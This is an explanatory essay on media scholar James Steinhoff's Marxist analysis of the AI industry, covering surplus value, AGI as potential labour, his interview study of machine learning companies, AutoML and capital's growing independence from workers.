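# James Steinhoff on artificial general intelligence and the autonomy of machines

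## Steinhoff's work and the Marxist terms it uses

James Steinhoff is a media scholar at University College Dublin who uses Karl Marx's economic theory to study the artificial intelligence industry. He argues that as machines become more capable, capital gains autonomy at the expense of workers. He studied English literature and philosophy at the University of Windsor in Ontario, earned a doctorate in media studies from the University of Western Ontario in 2019, and then held research posts in Washington and Toronto. University College Dublin's staff profile, *Dr James Steinhoff*, lists his field as the political economy of algorithmic technologies, data and digital labour. In the summer of 2025 he spent two months as a fellow in Berlin, where, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Ass. Prof. Dr. James Steinhoff*, he worked on the automation of software production.

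Six of his publications matter here:

- Steinhoff (2014), in *Transhumanism and Marxism*, compares Marxism with transhumanism, the movement for using technology to take people past their present bodily and mental limits, and argues that each side has something to learn from the other.
- Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019), in *Inhuman Power*, argue that AI on its current course will make people obsolete, or turn them into technologically enhanced wage workers, unless a communist revolution prevents it.
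- In his dissertation, *Critiquing the New Autonomy of Immaterial Labour* (2019), Steinhoff uses documents and interviews with people in AI companies to dispute the view that high-tech workers are becoming independent of capital.
- *Automation and Autonomy* (2021) is the book that grew out of the dissertation. It combines a history of the AI industry with a close account of how its workers produce machine learning software.
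- Steinhoff and Kjøsen (2021), in *Marxist Transhumanism or Transhumanist Marxism?*, introduce a journal issue they edited together, and hold that the hostility between the two camps is an accident of history.
- Steinhoff (2023), in *AI ethics as subordinated innovation network*, argues that large technology companies indirectly steer research on AI ethics and make use of its results.

The two works of 2019 overlap a good deal. Nick Dyer-Witheford, first author of *Inhuman Power*, also supervised the dissertation, in which Steinhoff thanks Atle Mikkola Kjøsen for introducing him to the reading of Marx that he uses. The joint book came out in June and the dissertation in November, so some of the bolder ideas that Steinhoff discusses alone came from all three writers.

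### Capital, labour and surplus value

In a list of recommended reading, Steinhoff calls Marx's *Capital* "the most important book about how machines function under capitalism". He uses its vocabulary in everything he writes on AI, and some of the words have meanings that differ from their everyday ones.

Capital is money that its owner invests in producing goods for sale, to end up with more money. Marx abbreviated this as M-C-M′. The owner spends money (M) on making a commodity (C), then sells it for a larger sum (M′), which can be invested again. Marx also used "capital" for the social relation that forces firms to keep investing this way. Labour means both wage workers and the work they do. Strictly speaking, workers sell their capacity to work for a certain time, which Marx called labour power.

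In an invented example, a firm spends 60 on equipment and materials that it uses up in making a product, and 40 on wages. It sells the product for 120, which is 20 more than the 100 it spent, so the surplus is 20.

Marx credited the 20 of profit to the workers, whereas an accountant might credit it to good management or a clever machine. On his account, the equipment and materials were worth 60 and added only that much to the product's value. The workers produced the other 60, which was new value, but received only 40 in wages. If they worked nine hours, they covered their wages in the first six and worked the last three for the firm. The 20 they produced in those three hours is surplus value, which Marx considered the source of profit.

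The machines in this example are fixed capital, which is lasting equipment that gradually transfers its own value to the product as it wears out but adds no new value. The 40 spent on wages is variable capital, which buys the work that adds new value. Marx grouped machines and raw materials together as "constant capital", while Steinhoff mostly contrasts fixed with variable capital. The difference matters little here because raw materials add no new value either. In DigiLabour's October 2021 interview, *Marxism and Work in the AI Industry*, Steinhoff said that machine learning matters most as fixed capital, that is, when a firm uses it in production. He added that few firms had yet adopted it.

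In Marx's theory, machines add no new value to a product. Marx measured value by labour time, meaning the average time a society needs to make something with its normal methods. He did not use the hours a particular firm takes, since slow work would then make a product worth more. A machine has no labour power to sell and earns no wage, so it cannot produce more value than it receives, as a worker can. This claim is as much a definition as a finding, and most economists today reject it and treat machines as productive in their own right. Steinhoff accepts the version held by the New Reading of Marx, a school that began among German students of the philosopher Theodor Adorno. This school treats value as a relation between people who exchange goods, not a substance inside the goods. However, Steinhoff asks whether a sufficiently advanced machine would still fit the rule.

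### Why firms replace workers with machines

A firm can increase its surplus by keeping people at work longer, but a day has only so many hours. The alternative is to shorten the part of the day in which workers cover their own wages. Machines do this across the economy by raising output per hour, which makes goods cheaper, including the food and housing that wages have to pay for.

Each firm, though, buys a machine to get ahead of its rivals, not to bring down the price of bread. Suppose the firm in the example installs a machine that halves the labour in its product. The market price stays near 120 for a while because everyone else still works in the old way, so the firm can keep the difference as extra profit or undercut the others. They must then buy the machine too or lose their customers. Once they all have it, the lower average labour time brings down the price, the first firm loses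 its advantage, and the firms start looking for the next machine. Marx wrote of the "coercive laws of competition". Steinhoff says in the AI ethics paper that these laws bind a firm whether it sells missiles, soap or AI, and whatever its owner believes.

In his dissertation, Steinhoff points out that two things slow the replacement of workers by machines. A machine has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and people who lose their jobs push wages down, which makes hiring people attractive again. He therefore expected AI to displace workers in stages and indirectly, without a sudden collapse of employment.

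Every firm tries to cut its wage bill, which is a problem for capital as a whole because, in Marx's theory, wages buy the only thing that adds new value. Suppose the invented firm and all its competitors now spend 90 on equipment and materials and 10 on wages. If workers still add 1.5 for each 1 they receive, the 10 spent on wages yields 15 of new value. The product sells for 105, so the surplus falls from 20 to 5 on the same outlay of 100. With no workers, a firm would spend 100 and get back 100. Firms can resist this fall for a time by getting more out of the remaining workers, but there is a limit to the value each worker can add in a day.

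Marx took the idea furthest in the "Fragment on Machines", a passage in notebooks that he never published. He imagines an economy in which machinery and applied science do nearly all the work while a few people supervise, and he concludes that capital "works towards its own dissolution". Some Marxists treat the passage as prophecy, but Steinhoff is wary of it because it could be a prediction, a thought experiment or even a parody of a view that Marx opposed. He also cites the Marx scholar Michael Heinrich, who argues that Marx had not yet worked out his theory of how machines raise surplus value when he wrote the passage. Steinhoff stays out of the long dispute among Marxists over whether profit rates must fall as machines multiply.

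The two halves of this argument can be judged separately. One can believe that competition makes firms adopt labour-saving machines without holding any view on whether labour is the source of value. The economist David Ricardo, who was not a Marxist, had concluded by 1821 that replacing workers with machinery is "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers", and *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* (Liu, 2025) applies Ricardo and Marx together to white-collar jobs. But the claim that automation deprives capital of surplus value depends on a view about the source of value, and anyone who thinks that machines create value has no reason to accept it.

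### Three things called autonomy

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it acts without an operator. Marx used "automatic" in a similar sense, for machinery that makes every movement needed to process the raw material and requires only occasional help. A warehouse robot that finds its own route is autonomous in this sense, even though its buyer owns it.

Workers have autonomy to the extent that they direct their own work. Rowena Barrett, who studies software work, uses "technical autonomy" for the freedom managers give developers to decide how best to write a program. Those developers still do not decide what the company builds or who keeps the revenue. Some of the theorists Steinhoff argues with have a much greater autonomy in mind, in which workers could organise production without the company.

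Steinhoff says that capital gains autonomy when it can keep growing with fewer workers. The phrase refers to how much the cycle of investment and profit depends on wage labour, and most of Steinhoff's claims about autonomy concern this dependence. It does not imply that capital is a person with plans. In Marx's view, even owners, like employees, are "personifications of economic relations" who act as competition requires.

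The invented firm shows why these easily confused meanings should be kept separate. Its machines might run all night unattended while the wage bill stays at 40, because the firm now employs engineers to maintain them. Its staff might choose their own hours and methods, and the firm might have to close if they left. Or the wage bill might fall to 10 although the new machines need constant supervision from the few remaining staff. Evidence that a machine can work alone is therefore not enough to show that capital can do without labour, and programmers who decide how they work may still be writing software that will replace them.

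### Immaterial labour theory

Steinhoff formed his view by arguing against post-operaismo, which holds nearly the opposite. This school descends from the Italian "workerism" of the 1950s and 1960s, which taught that workers' struggles drive capitalist development and that capital reacts to them. One of its writers, the sociologist Maurizio Lazzarato, defined immaterial labour in 1996 as "the labor that produces the informational and cultural content of the commodity". Two others, Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, made the idea famous in *Empire*. Steinhoff tries to give the strongest version of their argument, which is that computers and networks put the means of production into workers' hands and, to a large extent, into their heads. Workers can then cooperate across the network without a manager, using skills such as communication and invention that nobody can fully build into a machine.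 Firms no longer organise this activity and can only appropriate the results. Each gain in independence helps workers take over more technology, until capital can no longer sustain itself. Hardt and Negri see in this the "potential for a kind of spontaneous and elementary communism".

The AI industry is a good place to test the theory, because data scientists and machine learning engineers do immaterial labour if anyone does. They ought to show the new independence, but Steinhoff concluded from his interviews and documents that they do not have it. In *Automation and Autonomy* he argues that the theorists have mistaken the automation of labour for its liberation.

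Much depends on whether machines will always lack some human abilities. Hardt, Negri and their allies assume they will, but Steinhoff finds no argument for this in their books. He recalls that in 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described limits for AI that machine learning has since passed. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the limits of today's machines as permanent, though it doesn't prove that there are no limits.

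Steinhoff tests the theory on its most favourable case, which gives a negative result more weight. But Hardt and Negri use "immaterial labour" inconsistently. Sometimes it means computer work, and sometimes it means nearly everything that people do together, including care and conversation. They also tend to retreat from saying that workers have become independent to saying that there is a tendency in that direction. A study of AI companies can weaken the claim about programmers, but it provides much less evidence about nurses.

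### AGI and superintelligence

The dissertation also gives the definitions of advanced AI used in the rest of the argument. Steinhoff places machines on a scale of intelligence. A system ranks higher the more kinds of task it can handle and the less time, information and computing it needs. Narrow AI, which does one sort of thing, is low on the scale. His example is a system that recognises faces but cannot predict share prices.

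Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can apply what it learns to most kinds of task a person can do. Steinhoff describes this with a phrase from the AI researcher Luke Muehlhauser, "the ability to transfer learning from one domain to other domains". He follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining superintelligence as an AI that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many domains. Neither definition depends on whether the machine is conscious, who owns it or what they use it for. Steinhoff says that his analysis does not depend on whether a machine could be conscious either.

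In 2019 Steinhoff could write that every commercial AI system was narrow. Single models now handle a wide range of tasks, so the face recogniser is no longer typical of AI, but the scale is still useful. At the time, he regarded its top levels, AGI and superintelligence, as speculative, and apart from some remarks near the end his dissertation dealt only with what he called "actually-existing AI".

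## What his writings say about AGI and superintelligence

Some of what Steinhoff wrote in 2019 makes him sound like a sceptic about AGI. In the dissertation, he noted that by most assessments AGI, "if it is possible, lies far in the future". He considered superintelligence even more speculative. In the usual account, somebody builds an AGI and it upgrades itself until it has "god-like powers". He called this a "now-classic science fiction scenario" and remarked that it received serious academic discussion at places as prestigious as Oxford. He was equally dry about the technological singularity, using the words "the story goes" to retell the theory that a machine of roughly human ability would soon begin to improve itself and leave people far behind.

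Steinhoff acknowledged that people were trying to build AGI, citing a 2017 count of at least 45 active projects in universities and companies.

His phrase for the narrow systems he studied, "actually-existing AI", adapts "actually-existing socialism", a term people on the left once used for the Soviet bloc's imperfect version of what they had hoped for. In *Inhuman Power*, Dyer-Witheford and colleagues similarly describe "actually-existing AI-capitalism", a phase in which firms try out the technology unevenly. They thought this phase might last much longer than enthusiasts expected, collapse as the socialist states did, or lead to a transformed capitalism or a different kind of society. They questioned how soon and how far AI would develop, but left open the possibility of AGI.

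### Whether he calls AGI an ideology

Marxists use "ideology" for ideas that present one group's interest as the common interest, or as a future nobody can avoid. Much talk about AGI fits that description. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said it wanted to "solve intelligence" for the betterment of humanity, which makes a company's research programme sound like everybody's project.

In 2021, however, Steinhoff and Kjøsen quoted DeepMind's slogan and called the company's work "practical transhumanism", meaning that the largest technology firms were acting on transhumanist ambitions without necessarily joining the movement. Their other example was Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, which had recently shown a monkey playing Pong through a connection to its brain.

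Steinhoff and Kjøsen came closer to a charge of ideology in their criticism of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who made the singularity famous. In a 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would transform every part of human life and even death, yet he still expected a need for "business models". Steinhoff and Kjøsen objected that he could imagine the end of almost everything except capitalism, though they did not dispute here that machines might overtake people. They had a related complaint about left accelerationists, who want to speed up automation to get beyond capitalism, and warned that doing so might simply produce "superintelligent business models".

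*Inhuman Power* does use the word "ideological", though for other things. Khreiche's (2020) review in *Book Review* quotes its statement that "automation has an ideological function", because talk of automation can intimidate workers. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues were conceding a point to writers such as Astra Taylor, who stress how many people still work behind supposedly automatic systems, but they added that these writers underestimate the technology. Elsewhere, the book lists "ideological commitment", along with money and expertise, among the things that gave Google, where Kurzweil was a director of engineering, an exceptional position in commercial AI research, and it treats that commitment as a reason to take the company's plans seriously.

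"AGI is an ideology" is therefore a reader's summary of Steinhoff's position. It reasonably describes some of the promises he mocks, but leaves out his view that firms really are trying to build AGI.

*Inhuman Power* begins with Sanctuary Cognitive Systems, a Vancouver start-up that wanted to make humanoid robots with human-level minds. Its owner, Geordie Rose, admitted that nothing then in use was remotely close, but thought that success would mean "fundamentally altering the basis of capitalism itself". Dyer-Witheford and colleagues remark that this would be easy to dismiss if Sanctuary had not been competing with some of the world's most powerful capitalists. They name DeepMind, OpenAI and Vicarious, a company backed by Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos.

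Steinhoff and his co-authors argue that AI development aims at a level of automation that gives capital "unprecedented independence from labour". Rose's remark lends this claim some support, but otherwise they mostly infer it from Marx's theory of competition. Executives may have had quite different motives, such as scientific curiosity or fear of falling behind. The argument can accommodate such motives, because in Marx's theory automation cuts a firm's wage bill just as effectively whatever the firm's reason for automating.

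Other critics on the left reject talk of AGI more completely. An opinion piece in Common Dreams describes AGI and superintelligence as "closer to sci-fi than to reality" and urges readers to look at the systems already in use. Like Steinhoff, it argues that AI helps capital to dispense with labour. According to Trinity College Dublin's *AIdeology* (2025), Federico Cugurullo, a geographer at the college, argues instead that AI itself has become an ideology, a system of beliefs that shapes how people understand progress and humanity. Steinhoff is more interested in AI as equipment that firms buy and use.

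A critic who relies on AGI being a fantasy has to concede a little each time machines gain a new ability. Steinhoff, by contrast, had already criticised Hardt and Negri for assuming that machines would always lack certain human powers, and more capable machines make his argument about the replacement of workers more pressing.

### His 2019 view and the models of 2026

Readers can check how Steinhoff's view of AI has aged by using his own scale, which combines the range of tasks a system can do with how efficiently it uses time, information and computing. He included efficiency because nobody would call a program intelligent if it solved a hard problem by trying every possible answer for 400 million years.

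The general models of late 2026 have a far wider range than anything Steinhoff had in mind. One model can write software, prove theorems, translate and interpret images. He gave the example of a face recogniser that could not predict share prices. Current models can discuss a photograph and then analyse a company's shares, though their forecasts may be no better than anyone else's.

The models are also fast. They answer most questions in seconds, and as agents they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

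The models do less well on how much information and computing they need. Once trained, a model can often pick up a new task from a written instruction or a few examples. But training it takes very large data centres and more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, while a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of that much language. By Steinhoff's measure, the models have advanced a long way, although not as far as a list of their abilities would suggest.

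Whether current AI systems have reached AGI depends on how strictly one reads Steinhoff's definition. They carry learning from one field to another, but he also expected an AGI to act intelligently in a wide variety of contexts, which is a harder test if those contexts include plumbing and nursing. In 2019 he fairly reported that experts placed AGI "far in the future", and he gave Kurzweil's date of 2045 as an early estimate. That description of expert opinion now looks wrong. In a 2026 World Economic Forum podcast, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind seriously discussed what would happen after AGI arrived, though both run companies that gain from such expectations.

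The dissertation also helps explain why the argument continues. Steinhoff describes the "AI effect", in which people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a computer can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck observed that critics responded to each success by saying "that's not thinking". For the same reason, someone can use a general model every day and still believe that general AI is a fantasy.

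Progress in AI creates a different problem for Steinhoff because he relies on a theory in which only labour adds new value. In 2019 he wrote that advancing AI brought into view a point at which the concept of value "threatens to vanish". He and his two co-authors had already published an attempt to work out what might happen at that point.

### A machine that works for wages

The attempt is in the third chapter of *Inhuman Power*, "Perfect Machines, Inhuman Labour", and much of the credit belongs to Kjøsen. He had asked the question in a 2013 paper, *Do Androids Dream of Surplus Value?*, and published a German version in 2018. Steinhoff and Kjøsen describe the paper as applying Marx's theory of value to an imagined future with androids. The three authors may not agree on every detail of the book. In an interview with DigiLabour, Dyer-Witheford, the first author, called his comments a personal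 interpretation of a joint work.

Marx believed that only people labour. He classed working animals with machines, as fixed capital. He thought an animal simply does what its kind does, whereas a person can consider how and why to make something and then make it differently. The book argues that this distinction is too sharp, according to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a detailed summary of it. Animals and some machines have more of these abilities than Marx supposed. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, made moves that people would have called intuitive and creative if a human had played them.

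Even so, the authors do not regard AlphaGo as a worker, because it could only play Go. They think human labour is distinctive because a person can take on almost any task, including one that nobody had prepared them for. A machine with the same flexibility could also labour, and AGI would by definition have that flexibility. They think AGI might be able to labour without being conscious.

Steinhoff and his co-authors argue that although labour creates value, an AGI that labours does not necessarily do so. A firm that buys an AGI owns it as it might own a lathe. The AGI can make products cheaper by reducing the labour they require, but it is still fixed capital and adds no new value, however intelligent it is. In this theory, value comes from a relation between people who buy and sell, and an AGI owned as property is not a party to that relation.

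An AGI that belongs to a company is in a similar position to a slave. In the second volume of *Capital*, Marx wrote that money spent on buying a slave acts as fixed capital, which the owner recovers gradually over the slave's working life. The slave is as human and as skilled as a hired worker, but the owner has bought the person instead of a certain number of hours. Marxists have long disagreed about whether plantation slaves produced surplus value, which weakens the comparison. If slaves did, it is less clear why an AGI would need to earn a wage before it could do the same.

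For Steinhoff and his co-authors, an AGI would have to be what Marx called "doubly free" to become a source of value. Wage workers are free to sell their labour power because nobody owns them. They are also "free" of any property they could live on, so they have to sell it. An AGI would meet the first condition if the law treated it as a person that could make contracts. It would meet the second if it needed electricity and computing power and could get them only by paying for them. It would then have to find a job, compete with people and other AGIs, and keep its software up to date much as workers retrain. The money a firm spent on it would be wages, and in Marx's terms the AGI would have passed from fixed to variable capital.

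The chapter contrasts this worker with a machine that never wears out because it can copy itself from raw materials, an idea from the mathematician John von Neumann. The machine's value would fall towards zero, so it would add almost nothing to the cost of a product. According to Marx's theory, if every firm had such machines and no staff, none would make a surplus, even though the machine sounds ideal for its owner.

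The invented firm from the first section shows how much depends on the machine's status. The table is based on two assumptions: the workforce adds 60 of new value, as before, and an AGI's electricity and computing cost 10.

| Who does the work | Equipment and materials | Wages | New value | Price of product | Surplus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People, for wages | 60 | 40 | 60 | 120 | 20 |
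| Machines the firm owns | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| AGIs, for wages, using the same equipment | 100 | 10 | 60 | 160 | 50 |

An AGI might do the same work in the second and third rows. The firm owns it in the second and employs it in the third, and that difference alone raises the surplus from zero to 50. An economist who thinks machines are productive would expect a surplus in both cases.

People would do badly in the economy described in the third row. Someone whose food and housing cost 40 cannot undercut a competitor whose upkeep costs 10. Humanity might then become "outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital", a phrase Khreiche quotes from the chapter. Capitalism could continue without human workers, which is the opposite of what Marx expected from full automation in the "Fragment on Machines".

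### Reviews and objections

The two academic reviewers of *Inhuman Power* mainly criticised other parts of the book. Khreiche admired its use of Marx but thought that it covered ecology too briefly and that the AGI chapter could have used science fiction for more than illustration. Ozancan Bozkurt, who reviewed the book in 2023, also wanted more on climate but considered its use of science fiction a strength. *Inhuman Power* does mention the energy that data centres use and its contribution to global warming. Bozkurt accepted that research on animal behaviour had overturned Marx's belief that only human labour creates value. That overstates what the research shows, since a study of chimpanzees can show that they plan ahead but not that they produce value.

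Other Marxists defend the belief that only human labour creates value. Wright (2021), in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, states that "human labor, and human labor alone, is the ultimate cause of economic profit". Another left-wing article, Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift*, approvingly cites Kjøsen's android paper for saying that even sophisticated robots are "dead labour", Marx's term for past work stored up in machinery. *Inhuman Power* would accept this about any robot that a firm owns, but it disagrees with Wright about whether a machine could ever stop being dead labour. It argues that value depends on a worker's place in the economy, which a machine might one day occupy.

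Wright's concessions make the human-only rule harder to defend. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that he thinks people and things jointly cause every economic output, and that humans can be seen as very sophisticated machines. If so, it is hard to see why a machine that could do any human job should be excluded simply because it is not human.

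Wright also accepts a point made by Marx's critics that is a problem for both sides. One can measure the costs of an economy in labour time, but also in oil, corn or energy, and then calculate a "surplus oil value" in the same way. Choosing labour time as the measure therefore needs a reason, and so does counting a wage-earning AGI as labour. One could easily find out whether AGIs had bank accounts and paid for their own electricity, but no test of their abilities could show whether the 60 in the third row of the table is real.

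The thought experiment also leaves open how AGIs would become wage workers. A firm that owns an AGI already gets its work for the price of keeping it running, so it has little reason to free the machine and then hire it. In Marx's theory, firms as a whole would gain a new source of surplus value if machines became wage workers, but each firm would prefer to own its machines. The change would probably have to come from the law or from the AGIs themselves.

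## The interview study of AI companies and capital's independence from labour

Steinhoff's evidence that capital is becoming less dependent on workers comes from companies that make machine learning software. Machine learning programs find patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer has written. Between July 2017 and January 2018, Steinhoff interviewed people in these companies to find out whether they had the independence that immaterial labour theory attributes to them.

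Steinhoff sent 92 emails to AI companies, asking them to pass on an invitation or put up a poster, and fewer than 20 replied. Some volunteers came by word of mouth. He held 16 interviews and discarded one, with a manager at a utility that used AI but did not sell it. The other 15 were with five chief executives and ten workers (four scientists, three engineers, a programmer, an intern and a doctoral student). Eleven of these people worked at start-ups, three of them at start-ups inside larger firms. The interviews lasted about an hour on average, and he kept them anonymous because criticising an employer can have consequences. He dropped a question about income after the first three people refused to answer it.

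Besides the interviews, Steinhoff used trade surveys, textbooks, software manuals, technology journalism and companies' descriptions of their own products. Much of what he reports about automation comes from these documents.

Steinhoff acknowledges gaps in the study. He interviewed only 15 people, all of them men, although he had written to several prominent women in the field. He interviewed none of the low-paid people who label data, because he did not yet know how much AI depended on them. He also did not watch anyone at work or speak to the firms that buy AI. He reached many of his interviewees through their employers, which may have favoured companies with contented staff. The study can show how some people in the industry worked, but not how common their experience was.

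### How the companies worked

Machine learning had three stages. Workers first collected data, corrected errors and chose "features", the measurements from which a program learns. A data scientist might use the payment dates in a bank's records to calculate how often each customer pays late. An algorithm then trained a model on the data. Most commercial systems needed labelled examples, such as thousands of photographs that people had marked as showing a stop sign or not. Finally, engineers built the model into other software and retrained it when conditions changed.

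Most of the labour went into preparing the data. A 2016 industry survey that Steinhoff cites found that data scientists spent 60% of their time cleaning and organising data and another 19% collecting it.

Nearly everyone Steinhoff interviewed worked under some version of Agile, a method that divides software development into "sprints" of a week to a month, each of which should end in working software. In Scrum, a popular version, the team decides how to do its tasks and meets for about 15 minutes a day to report progress. One engineer said that managers treated deadlines as promises, and that anyone who missed one had to give daily or even hourly updates. The engineer's chief executive had called a 40-hour week mediocre.

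The workers generally liked Scrum and Agile. A lead scientist said he had no say in which projects the company took on but "complete autonomy" in how he carried them out. Steinhoff regards this freedom as provisional because he thinks managers, who cannot specify such work in advance, monitor the experts until they can automate the work. He supports this with a Scrum handbook that compares software development to a chemical plant, which needs frequent inspection until engineers understand the process well enough to automate it. He quotes no manager who planned to replace a team this way. He says JIRA, a program for tracking projects, could take screenshots of everyone's work as often as once a minute, but he took this from a guide to the software and quotes nobody whose employer did it.

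The interviews provide better evidence about who controlled production. Workers did not choose the projects, and most of the heavy computing ran on machines owned by Google, Amazon or Microsoft, even when the software was free. These findings count against the idea that programmers were already escaping from capital.

### Automating the people who automate

Steinhoff was surprised to learn that companies were already automating parts of AI work. One data scientist said his company used to clean data in Excel but now had programs that did it. In the DigiLabour interview, Steinhoff described how companies split data science into parts and gave the routine ones to less valuable data analysts or to software. According to job-site figures in his dissertation, data analysts in the United States earned about $65,500 a year and data scientists about $120,300.

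Large firms also tried to increase the supply of these workers. In *The Proletarianization of Data Science* (2022), Steinhoff describes data science labour as a scarce commodity and argues that powerful American technology companies increasingly train a workforce to suit their own needs. Training more people can make their labour cheaper, but the firm still depends on that labour.

Steinhoff's interviewees disagreed about how far programming would be automated. One programmer thought that 70 to 80% of it was drudgery that would disappear. He was applying for a doctorate in mathematics, which he hoped would take longer to automate, though AI models now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. One chief executive expected that within 20 years people would describe an app aloud and a computer would build it, while another said of programs that write programs, "It does not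 work." Several interviewees wanted more automation to spare them tedious tasks.

### How AutoML works

The interviewees knew little about how this automation worked, but one of them mentioned "hyperparameter optimization", the automatic choice of settings that people otherwise pick before they train a model. That led Steinhoff to AutoML (automatic machine learning), which he then researched from documents.

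Suppose a maker of car parts wants to predict which batches will be defective. A complete AutoML system would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer supplies records of past batches, including which ones turned out to be defective.
2. The software corrects simple errors, fills in missing values and looks for useful features.
3. It assembles candidate models with different designs and settings.
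4. It trains each candidate on some of the records and tests it on the rest.
5. It uses the scores to choose new candidates, and repeats the process until the time or computing budget runs out.
6. It delivers the best model in a form that other software can use.

According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, the user uploads data, clicks through a few screens and returns some hours later to a model that may be "good enough".

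Steinhoff cites an estimate that a typical ten-layer neural network has about 10 billion possible designs, so testing them all at one second each would take more than 300 years. He calls the search method "brute force", but many systems use earlier scores to decide which designs to try next.

In April 2019 a Google system came second in a contest against expert data scientists on this same problem of defective car parts. The result was impressive, although the organisers had already chosen the question, assembled the data and decided how to score the answers, all of which a company has to do for itself. AutoML at the time also worked mainly with labelled data, so software that replaced a data scientist might still need people to do the labelling.

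### Taylorism and synthetic automation

Frederick Taylor, an American engineer, developed "scientific management" around 1900. Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, quotes his advice that managers should collect workers' traditional knowledge and reduce it to "rules, laws, and formulae". Once a job is written down step by step, a firm can give the steps to lower-paid workers or build a machine to carry them out. Steinhoff calls writing down work in this way "codification". The makers of some early AI systems also used it when they interviewed experts and turned the answers into rules.

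Work is hard to codify when experts cannot explain how they do it. One engineer told Steinhoff that there was a lot of "dark art" in designing neural networks, and that companies paid people well to be "better than random" at it. AutoML can try thousands of designs without anyone finding out why an expert would prefer one. Steinhoff calls this synthetic automation because the firm builds the automatic process from data other than observations of people at work.

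The contrast with Taylorism is less sharp than Steinhoff makes it. In O'Reilly's account, data scientists were already testing one model after another in a loop, and some developers noticed this and built a product around it. The developers had, in effect, codified the outline of the job, though not the experts' intuition. Pasquinelli discusses an older theory, from Adam Smith and Charles Babbage, that inventors design machines by imitating how workers have already divided a task. AutoML partly fits that theory, because it follows the stages that data scientists used. It is new in that it can make choices within a stage without learning how an expert makes them.

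### The real autonomy of capital

Workers whose skills managers cannot copy have some protection against replacement, but synthetic automation could remove it. Firms might also use AI to build better AI, needing fewer people each time. Steinhoff extends this reasoning to the real autonomy of capital, in which capital would grow without depending on human workers.

Ricardo had already imagined machinery doing all the work. In that case, he wrote, "Nobody would be entitled to consume anything who was not a capitalist". His capitalists are still people, who own the machinery and live on what it produces.

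In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Land began to describe capital as a feedback process that had so far run on human beings, as software runs on hardware, but would move to computers when that became possible. Steinhoff finds it plausible that capital and AI develop in the same direction, because each uses its own results to expand further. But he expresses "disdain" for Land's later far-right writing and denies that humanity is destined for subjugation. He also thinks Land missed a weakness in automated capital. Firms that rely on models nobody understands might not notice when an opponent feeds those models misleading data.

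Steinhoff takes the phrase "real autonomy" from the Slovenian theorist Primož Krašovec, along with the idea that competition drives the process regardless of what people want, but he rejects Krašovec's account of value. Krašovec imagines an app that gives yoga advice and argues that the company must be exploiting the app, since the app does most of the work and the company makes a profit. Steinhoff replies that the app is fixed capital, like any other machine a firm owns.

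An obvious objection is that somebody has to buy the goods. Krašovec, in *Automated Consumption*, answers that everyday shopping is negligible beside trade within capital, mainly in financial instruments. This is a weak answer, because the same share can be traded many times a day without creating demand for more goods or more capacity to produce them. Firms buying machines and electricity from each other would be a better example, although it is unclear how long they would keep expanding if hardly anyone bought a final product.

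A further difficulty is that, in Marx's theory, the hypothetical firm with no workers has no surplus with which to grow. Steinhoff's solution is the wage-earning AGI of *Inhuman Power*, so in his own theory AutoML alone cannot lead to real autonomy.

If capital did reach that point, people would become what Marx called a surplus population, workers whom capital does not need. Marx mostly treated this population as growing and shrinking with the business cycle. Endnotes, a collective of Marxist writers, argued in 2010 that it tends to grow over the long run, because labour-saving methods spread from one industry to another. Steinhoff imagines the extreme case, an economy of machines in which destitute people live on whatever they can get from it. He sees signs of the milder, long-run growth in migration and insecure platform work, but both have many other causes. *AI and the Informalization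 of the Global Workforce* (2026) suggests a less extreme outcome, in which economies grow without adding formal jobs and people do informal work instead.

Steinhoff hedges all this. He calls automation without codification a sign of a "possible tendency" and describes the autonomy that capital gains from AutoML as "embryonic". He allows that real autonomy may concern "only future generations", and gives no date for it. He also says nobody knows how widely firms could apply the technique.

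Even as a tendency, capital's independence from labour goes far beyond what Steinhoff found. By one estimate he cites, only 22,000 people worldwide could do serious AI research in 2018. Replacing them all would barely change how much the world economy depends on wage labour. The wider claim holds only if synthetic automation works in many other jobs at a lower cost than wages, and if firms don't hire people for as much new work elsewhere. A study of AI companies cannot establish either condition. Anthony J. Duben, who reviewed *Automation and Autonomy* in 2022, called the book "basically a philosophical treatise", which is a fair description of this part of the argument.

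### Data without people

Machine learning depends on people for data as well as for programming. In *Toward a political economy of synthetic data*, Steinhoff (2022) argues that companies are trying to reduce this dependence too. They get much of their data by watching what people do, but the public and regulators increasingly resist this. Companies can instead generate synthetic data, such as artificial customer records or images of streets that do not exist. Steinhoff thinks synthetic data appeals to companies both because it avoids privacy rules and because "severing data from human subjectivity" helps them automate the production of AI.

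How much this reduces dependence on people varies with the method. In his dissertation, Steinhoff describes a system that generates artificial data, with "no significant difference" in accuracy between models built with that data and models built with real data. But such systems usually learn from real records what plausible ones look like, so they extend the supply of human data without replacing it. A simulator can reduce that dependence further. DeepMind's program learned Atari games by playing them, using only the pixels on the screen and the score. Nobody had to show it how to play, although people had written the games and chosen the score as the goal.

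### AI work in 2025 and 2026

Steinhoff was right that highly skilled AI work could be automated. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. The chief executive who expected software jobs to last 20 years was, if anything, too cautious about the pace of automation.

Automating programming has turned out to involve a mixture of methods. Language models learn to program from enormous amounts of code and text that people wrote, so they capture workers' knowledge without managers having to observe and time anyone at work. Developers then improve the models by letting them attempt tasks and reinforcing what succeeds. When a computer can check the answer, for example by running tests on a program, this comes close to synthetic automation.

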